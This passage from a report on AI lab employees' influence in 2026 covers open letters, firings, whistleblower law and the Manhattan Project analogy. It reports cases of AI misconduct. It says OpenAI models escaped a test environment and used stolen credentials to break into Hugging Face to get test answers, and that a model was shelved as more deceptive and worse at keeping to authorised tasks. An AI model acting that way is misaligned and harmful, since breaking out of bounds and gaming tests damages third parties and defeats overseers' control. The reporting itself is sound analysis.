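OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained the same two limits, although it also allowed all lawful uses. After criticism from staff and customers, he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI tightened the wording on domestic surveillance. In late April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within days, The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement to do it.

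A similar letter had stopped a military contract at Google eight years earlier. By 2026 Google had dropped its promise about weapons, and the government had just shown how it might treat a supplier that refused. Either could explain why the result was different this time.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic's refusal was a much bolder stand than any of the letters, and it came from the chief executive, who did not need a petition to act. But the military could still buy from OpenAI and Google, much as it had replaced Google with Palantir.

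### The letter of 28 July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked other companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

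A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. The signers said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They said nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They added that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole field.

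The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

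The statement had 1,171 signers on 29 July and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Szilárd's 1945 petition would have needed the signatures of Oppenheimer and Compton to be comparable.

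The signers were still a small minority of the staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count from the first evening, which compared the signatures with employee numbers on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The combined share was about 4 percent, close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter, though the Maven organisers had had weeks to collect names. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI had signed.

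OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Their employees who signed it were publicly agreeing with management, so it would be misleading to call it a protest. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

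Some people who shared the signers' fears criticised the statement's mild wording. Nate Soares of MIRI went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He noted that in the first sentence the signers wrote only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", although some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation above 90 percent and others at 2 to 20 percent. He argued that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge's safety would close it. Mowshowitz thought most of this was fair but defended the drafting, saying that stronger words such as "stop" would have lost many signatures. Szilárd had cut the line about annihilating cities from his petition for the same reason. The policy analyst Tim Fist complained that the signers did not describe the tools they wanted or give lawmakers evidence of the danger.

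| | Szilárd petition, July 1945 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 70, at one laboratory | 1,324 by 2 August, at several competing companies |
| Seniority | Mostly working scientists, with few of the project's leaders | Ordinary staff, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
| Secrecy | Classified, and unpublished for years | Public from the first day |
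| Employer's response | The Army held it for about a week and kept lists of the signers | OpenAI helped with the wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Effect | None on the bombing | No clear effect on the government, and a possible one on the companies' pledges in September |

Several signers made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that improves AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

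### How Washington answered

In the two months before the letter appeared, according to Nolan, the Trump administration's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could evidently slow down a single model. The signers wanted a way to slow every company and country at once and to check that they were complying, which the government had not tried.

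In September more people inside the companies spoke out. On the 6th, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. News of his resignation spread widely online and reached members of Congress.

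Within days Amodei published an essay saying the industry had to slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and he asked for a waiver from competition law, which can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as illegal collusion. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would make the same promise about evaluators, and Musk agreed with the call to slow down.

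Trump rejected it the next day. He said "guardrails" were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His former AI adviser, David Sacks, told the companies to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A week later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, similarly said on television that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*).

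Kratsios had a point, since nothing prevented Anthropic or OpenAI from training fewer models. But the signers had already argued that this would not work, because a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a rival and the field as a whole would hardly slow.

By the end of the month the White House had softened its position a little. Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, and on 29 September he and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as voluntary and notes that Trump had called safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought the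 administration was almost alone in opposing rules for AI, and contrasted it even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious place to develop the tools that the signers wanted. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and that this raised doubts about their independence. Closer ties to the White House might give the staff more influence, but they would also make it harder for other governments to trust the centre's findings, and international pacing would depend on that trust.

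One reader of Mowshowitz's post had expected little from the letter, because they thought such letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023. They compared this one to the physicists' appeals over nuclear weapons, which politicians largely ignored. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials don't know which technical worries matter, and a credible public warning gives them cover to act. The two views are compatible, since the letter may have made it easier for members of Congress to write bills without helping those bills pass.

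### Delays that the companies chose

The companies did more than the government, although they had several reasons to. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Altman had said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face forced the company to stop training, so the incident probably influenced this pause more than the letter that followed it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to keep the pause until independent oversight existed.

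OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

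Here a researcher's judgement stopped a product, which no scientist at Los Alamos or the Met Lab was in a position to do. Jain had also signed the July letter, but the stated reason for the decision was test results, and even a company with no interest in pacing might hesitate to sell a model that deceives its customers. Customers soon had a replacement, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

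In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

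In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, as does everyone else's work. The estimate rests on uncertain modeling assumptions, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix something important. But even if the estimate is several times too low, it supports the signers' claim in July that one company cannot slow the field by itself, and it counts against Kratsios's suggestion that worried companies should just stop.

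### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang helped lead a programme for showing that models are safe and, according to the three researchers, coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular.

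OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it published no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

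The researchers replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they posted on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's rules at the time. They said that the Hugging Face investigation required close contact with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. They denied leaking information for a September article about new OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The leak had hurt them, because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits for such models.

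Each of them reported a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
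| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that their contacts with the evaluator were at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations, including their request to keep outside auditors. The research leader also wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

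Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the messages. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith while helping an auditor, and an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. A company may also have legal reasons for not publishing a former employee's misconduct. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its silence leaves the remaining staff to guess what they may tell an evaluator, and the three researchers described colleagues who had become afraid to speak. Historians have the same difficulty judging the Army's motive for keeping lists of signers after the Szilárd petition.

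### What the law protects

An employee who suspects retaliation usually has to prove why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company notices the dismissal.

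Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They are little help to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous, because building a dangerous model is mostly legal. Senators introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI employees who report either crimes or serious dangers, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen and pass the proposals before it.

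California went further with a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, and it requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, which was one of the Right to Warn signers' requests. But Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers such a risk has weaker protection.

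Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety, so they may well have qualified under the California law. But it protects only reports to state and federal authorities and to managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem, not reports to private evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, the law might not have helped him. Voluntary outside evaluation relies on employees talking candidly to the evaluators, and the law barely addresses whether they can do so safely.

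### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want the government to regulate them, but they also influence what the regulations would be. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators of AI models to have a licence, would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws.

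The requirement to prove imminent catastrophe is hard to reconcile with the July letter, which Amodei and several of his cofounders had signed. The signers wanted time to prepare before anyone could be sure of the danger, whereas a court would need convincing evidence of a particular disaster. Anthropic could answer that a weak law is better than none, and that a bill has to get past senators who had just blocked stronger ones. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

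The scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill in 1945 also objected to a text that officials and senior colleagues had prepared in private. In both cases, publication allowed critics to force changes. Most critics of Anthropic's bill were advocates outside the company, so this is weak evidence of what its own researchers can influence.

### Talks between the United States and China

The talks between the United States and China come closer to what the signers requested than anything else governments did in 2026. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Kratsios had said that month that the point of talking to China was to avoid shared risks.

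Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. The agreement Bessent described resembles one of the limits Anthropic had insisted on in February, but Anthropic wanted its limit written into a contract.

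None of this controls the pace of AI research, because the governments have announced no limits and no way to inspect each other's laboratories. The Baruch Plan's negotiators also got stuck on inspection. A channel for incidents would still be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system, or the reverse. Governments that can exchange embarrassing information this way might also find it easier to discuss inspection later.

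There is no good evidence that researchers brought about the dialogue. Both governments had reasons of their own, including a summer in which AI agents attacked other people's computers. The letter may have helped to make the subject respectable, but a stronger claim would need confirmation from a senior official or a diplomat.

### How much came from the researchers

Researchers' influence in 2026 is difficult to isolate because the attack on Hugging Face alarmed staff, executives and politicians at once. A letter in July and a pledge in September may both have been responses to it. Many of the executives had also signed the letter, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. Researchers' influence is easier to see when they wanted something their employer did not.

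AI researchers have influenced a few decisions at their companies. Google's management wanted the Maven contract and OpenAI's board wanted Altman gone, and both gave way to their staff. OpenAI gave up its hold over former employees' equity once Kokotajlo's case became public. More recently, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans for a further political donation of $25 million. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, presents this as an example of the researchers' power over company policy, although Brockman may have had other reasons too.

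The employer could make all of these decisions alone. Researchers have had little influence on decisions that needed the government's agreement. They could stop Google from working on Maven but could not stop the military from finding another contractor, and in 2026 they could not get their own companies to support Anthropic.

Some researchers have therefore started spending money on elections, which the scientists of 1945 could not have done on any scale. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, five Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million to Public First, a group that later funded support for Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress who favours AI regulation. Daniel Ziegler, a Right to Warn signer who now works at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to another committee supporting Bores. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn,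 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a group set up partly to oppose the political network that Brockman funds. Brockman and his wife have given $50 million to that network and a pro-Trump group, far more than the researchers have given.

Their stronger asset is that they are hard to replace. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that offends them can lose them to a competitor within weeks. This gives them more bargaining power than the physicists, who could refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb but had no rival project to join. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect this power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work of developing new models. If the July signers were right that this automation is close, researchers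 will soon have little influence over companies by threatening to resign.

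## The argument over whether the comparison holds

People who argue about AI policy draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Some want the United States to repeat it. Others think the physicists joined a race that was not happening and that AI researchers could make the same mistake. Critics of both camps doubt that a government weapons programme is much of a guide to companies that sell a product.

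### From an academic question to a slogan

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking), was one Manhattan Project away. They argued that money helps only once researchers have broken a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. The US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists did know, and Levin and Maas called this stage a runway. They estimated that an AGI project at that stage, funded at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, would cost about $80 billion a year, "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

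They were wrong about the private sector, which started the sprint without the government. Many later objections to the comparison begin from that fact. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported well over $300 billion of capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI.

The idea of a government project became popular in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that Washington would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department also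 announced online that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

The White House made the same comparison in November 2025 when it launched its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. The programme does not merge the frontier AI labs or stop their staff from publishing, so the resemblance to Los Alamos is mostly rhetorical. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, objects that the rhetoric makes any limit on those companies look unpatriotic.

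*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that the government build models more powerful than companies could afford, in data centres cut off from the internet, to study how they go wrong. The analogy fits this proposal in one respect, since the wartime project also aimed to master a technology rather than slow it down. That aim is also the main worry about the proposal, because the government would have to build the dangerous models before it could study them.

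### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner thinks no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. His best argument is that a company cannot keep a determined government from stealing its model weights. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the research organisation RAND similarly found that preventing such thefts may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The public cases, such as Linwei Ding's theft from Google, do not establish that, but there could be spies the public does not know about, as Fuchs was in 1945.

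The history of the bomb only partly supports the security argument. Guards and vetting might protect a very large file of model weights much as they protected plutonium. But they protected ideas poorly, and Ord infers from the wartime leaks that key AI ideas would escape even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

Aschenbrenner also objects to letting a chief executive, or a nonprofit board like the one that dismissed Altman, control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Courts, a constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, and nothing similar restrains a company's founder. I doubt many people would defend private control, but the wartime chain of command was less reassuring than he suggests, because an elected leader in charge of a secret project may not know what it is doing. The Army kept Szilárd's petition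 from the President, and some historians think Truman did not understand that the target was a city.

Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast. He expected the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government. By December 2026 they had not, and President Trump had signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies instead of taking them over. The forecast still has two years to run. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that Aschenbrenner's premises could be right and a takeover still not follow. AI might be like electricity, which armies need but can buy. So far the Defense Department has mostly behaved like a customer, though a heavy-handed one. When Anthropic refused its terms, the department tried to blacklist the company and bought from OpenAI and Google.

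Aschenbrenner acknowledges that researchers in his project would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and have "reduced freedom to leave". If the labs had merged, there would also be no American rival to join. They would then be in much the same position as the physicists, and the wartime record would be a far better guide to AI researchers' influence than it is now.

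### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would intervene if the United States ran such a project. They adapted nuclear deterrence into what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz summarises it, each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, and this shared vulnerability might deter both from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence.

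The sabotage has a wartime precedent. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at the plant that supplied heavy water to the German uranium programme. But Norway and Britain were already at war with Germany, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. It also cites critics of the deterrence scheme, including David Abecassis of MIRI, who proposed changes the scheme would need in order to work.

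In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. People who want a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a government that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The Franck Report contained the same warning about the bomb. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that the power gained from superintelligence would undermine democracy in the winning country.

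Levin and Maas described the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, but a later paper concludes that it is a trust dilemma. The two dilemmas differ in how a government ranks the possible outcomes.

| Rank for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races while the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | It races while the other holds back |
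| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It holds back while the other races | It holds back while the other races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma it does better by holding back if it is confident that the other will too. Which dilemma they face depends largely on how dangerous winning the race would be. Suppose a government values sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at 100, joint restraint at 70 and a catastrophe at zero. If racing while the other holds back would lead to either sole possession or catastrophe, the government should prefer joint restraint once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30 percent.

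The bomb is not an encouraging example of either dilemma, since Stalin would probably have kept pursuing his bomb whatever the Americans offered. But neither government in 1946 feared that its bombs would escape its control and act on their own. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to fear that about AI, they would have a common interest that Truman and Stalin lacked. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is achievable depends on leaders believing in the danger, and in September 2026 Trump was calling warnings about it a hoax.

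### Belfield's mistaken race

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that the physicists' worst mistake was sprinting to build a bomb out of fear of a German one. Germany had decided in June 1942 not to build one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same materials and workers. In Belfield's view, the American project therefore deterred nobody and mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

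Belfield's other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961. It turned out to have four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield concludes that AI experts should check that there really is a race, be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily. He accepts that the physicists may have been right to join, given what they knew at the time.

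That concession limits the argument about 1942 but not about the winter of 1944, when Groves knew that Germany had no bomb and most of the scientists did not. The episode is the best support for Belfield's suspicion of secrecy. His suggestion that the sprint brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade is much less certain, because Britain had already concluded that a bomb was feasible and the Soviet Union had begun a small programme before Hiroshima.

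AI researchers can check whether they are in a race more easily than the physicists could, because their competitors sell or give away their models. In early December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models, so the competition between companies is real. But this does not show that China's government is racing to build superintelligence, or that Chinese companies would keep going if the Americans stopped. An American researcher who cites the Chinese models as a reason to hurry may still be making the mistake Belfield describes.

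### Why people build what they fear

In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the law professor Roberto Tallarita asks why people at frontier AI labs keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. He looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. The reasons he finds include the beliefs that scientific discoveries are inevitable and that the enemy will build the weapon anyway, the prestige that nuclear weapons give a country, and an inability to believe that the worst could happen.

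As evidence for the second reason, he cites the 1940 memorandum in which Frisch and Peierls wrote that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. They recommended work on it anyway, because they thought only the threat of a similar bomb could counter a German one. He also cites James Chadwick, who later led the British mission and decided in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb. Chadwick started taking sleeping pills and told an interviewer 28 years later that he had taken them every night since.

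For the last reason, Tallarita cites a 1904 talk in which the chemist Frederick Soddy said that whoever released the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, though Soddy did not think it likely. Tallarita admits to something similar: he read about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 but made no serious change to his life.

Tallarita concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. I think this conflates two kinds of inevitability. Physicists in several countries saw what fission might do within months of its discovery, so the knowledge was close to inevitable. Only one country built a bomb during the war, and Germany, which had much the same knowledge, chose not to try. The decision in 1942 to pay for a bomb was not inevitable in the way the discovery was, and a few years' delay could have mattered a good deal.

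Rotblat's list of what leading scientists told themselves, based on his colleagues at Los Alamos, put curiosity first and also included fear for their careers. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks what researchers at today's labs tell themselves. A similar list for AI would have to include money, since a researcher at one of these labs can be curious, frightened of China and about to become rich all at once.

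### The critics on release and profit

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy mainly because AI models are released to the public. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she compares the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of executives such as Altman and Amodei to release a model. The President's decision could kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from releasing a model comes later, when strangers use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. She quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to a public release.

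Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the President having sole authority to use them. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with threats from advanced AI.

An executive's authority is less complete than a President's, however, since the government delayed three models in 2026. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Presidential control of the bomb also began partly as a restraint, when Truman stopped the Army from using a third bomb without asking him.

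Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks the analogy is too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that people choose historical parallels whose endings they can accept, and so talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He thinks political economy separates AI from the bomb, and repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The Argentine analyst Esteban Actis made a similar comparison and predicted that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy.

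In his *Financial Times* column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), Tooze argues that the Manhattan Project was a model of state industrial policy, while today's AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash and now depend increasingly on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people immediately suspect them of protecting their market position. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) also stresses that private companies own AI's intellectual property and supply the investment. He thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

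The record supports Tooze on the bomb. The project was a small part of American war spending, and DuPont, which built the Hanford plutonium plant, agreed to a fee of one dollar. He acknowledges that profit entered the nuclear arms race later. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the race between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

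His picture of bomb-makers troubled by their consciences is too flattering, though. By Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues had no moral doubts, and Groves worried about what would happen to everyone's reputation if the bomb went unused. Government employees can also be reluctant to stop. The profit motive doesn't rule out all restraint at the AI companies, since OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed training one. But restraint costs companies money, and an outright halt would cost far more than a six-week delay.

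### Can a comparison teach through its differences?

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The studies cover the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She finds that researchers largely agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology. AI is software with many uses, it changes quickly, private companies lead the work, and governments do not agree about its risks.

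Her main claim is that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Nuclear history supplies examples of what not to do, and concepts, such as deterrence, that help people state exactly how AI is different. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of uranium mines. In one of the studies she reviews, Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, as a physical input that governments could control. They point out that chips are harder to detect, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Comparing the two therefore shows where control of chips could fail.

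This is persuasive, but the review was bound to make the analogy look useful. Hatz included only studies that engage with a nuclear case and use it to make recommendations, so a two-page dismissal of the whole comparison would not qualify. The literature also exaggerates some of the differences between the two cases. Several authors contrast today's disagreement about AI with a unified response to Hiroshima, but by 1946 the Americans and Soviets could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

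Most of this work is about what governments should do. It discusses scientists mainly in connection with Szilárd's secrecy campaign, and Hatz's four subjects do not include scientists' power over their employers. Commentators who do address that power disagree about it. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the wartime scientists felt impotent because they lacked the authority to set limits. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore responsibility. Each describes part of the record, since the physicists helped to start the project but could not control how the bomb was used. Which description fits AI researchers better depends on how their working conditions differ from the physicists'.

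### Several employers instead of one

A physicist who wanted to work on the bomb in the United States had one possible employer. Leaving was legal, but it meant giving up the field for the rest of the war, and a young man who left risked being drafted. An AI researcher who leaves one lab can join another. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made news in September 2026, had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Philbrick (2026). A company that wants to keep such researchers has to listen to them. OpenAI's board gave in to its employees in 2023 because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs.

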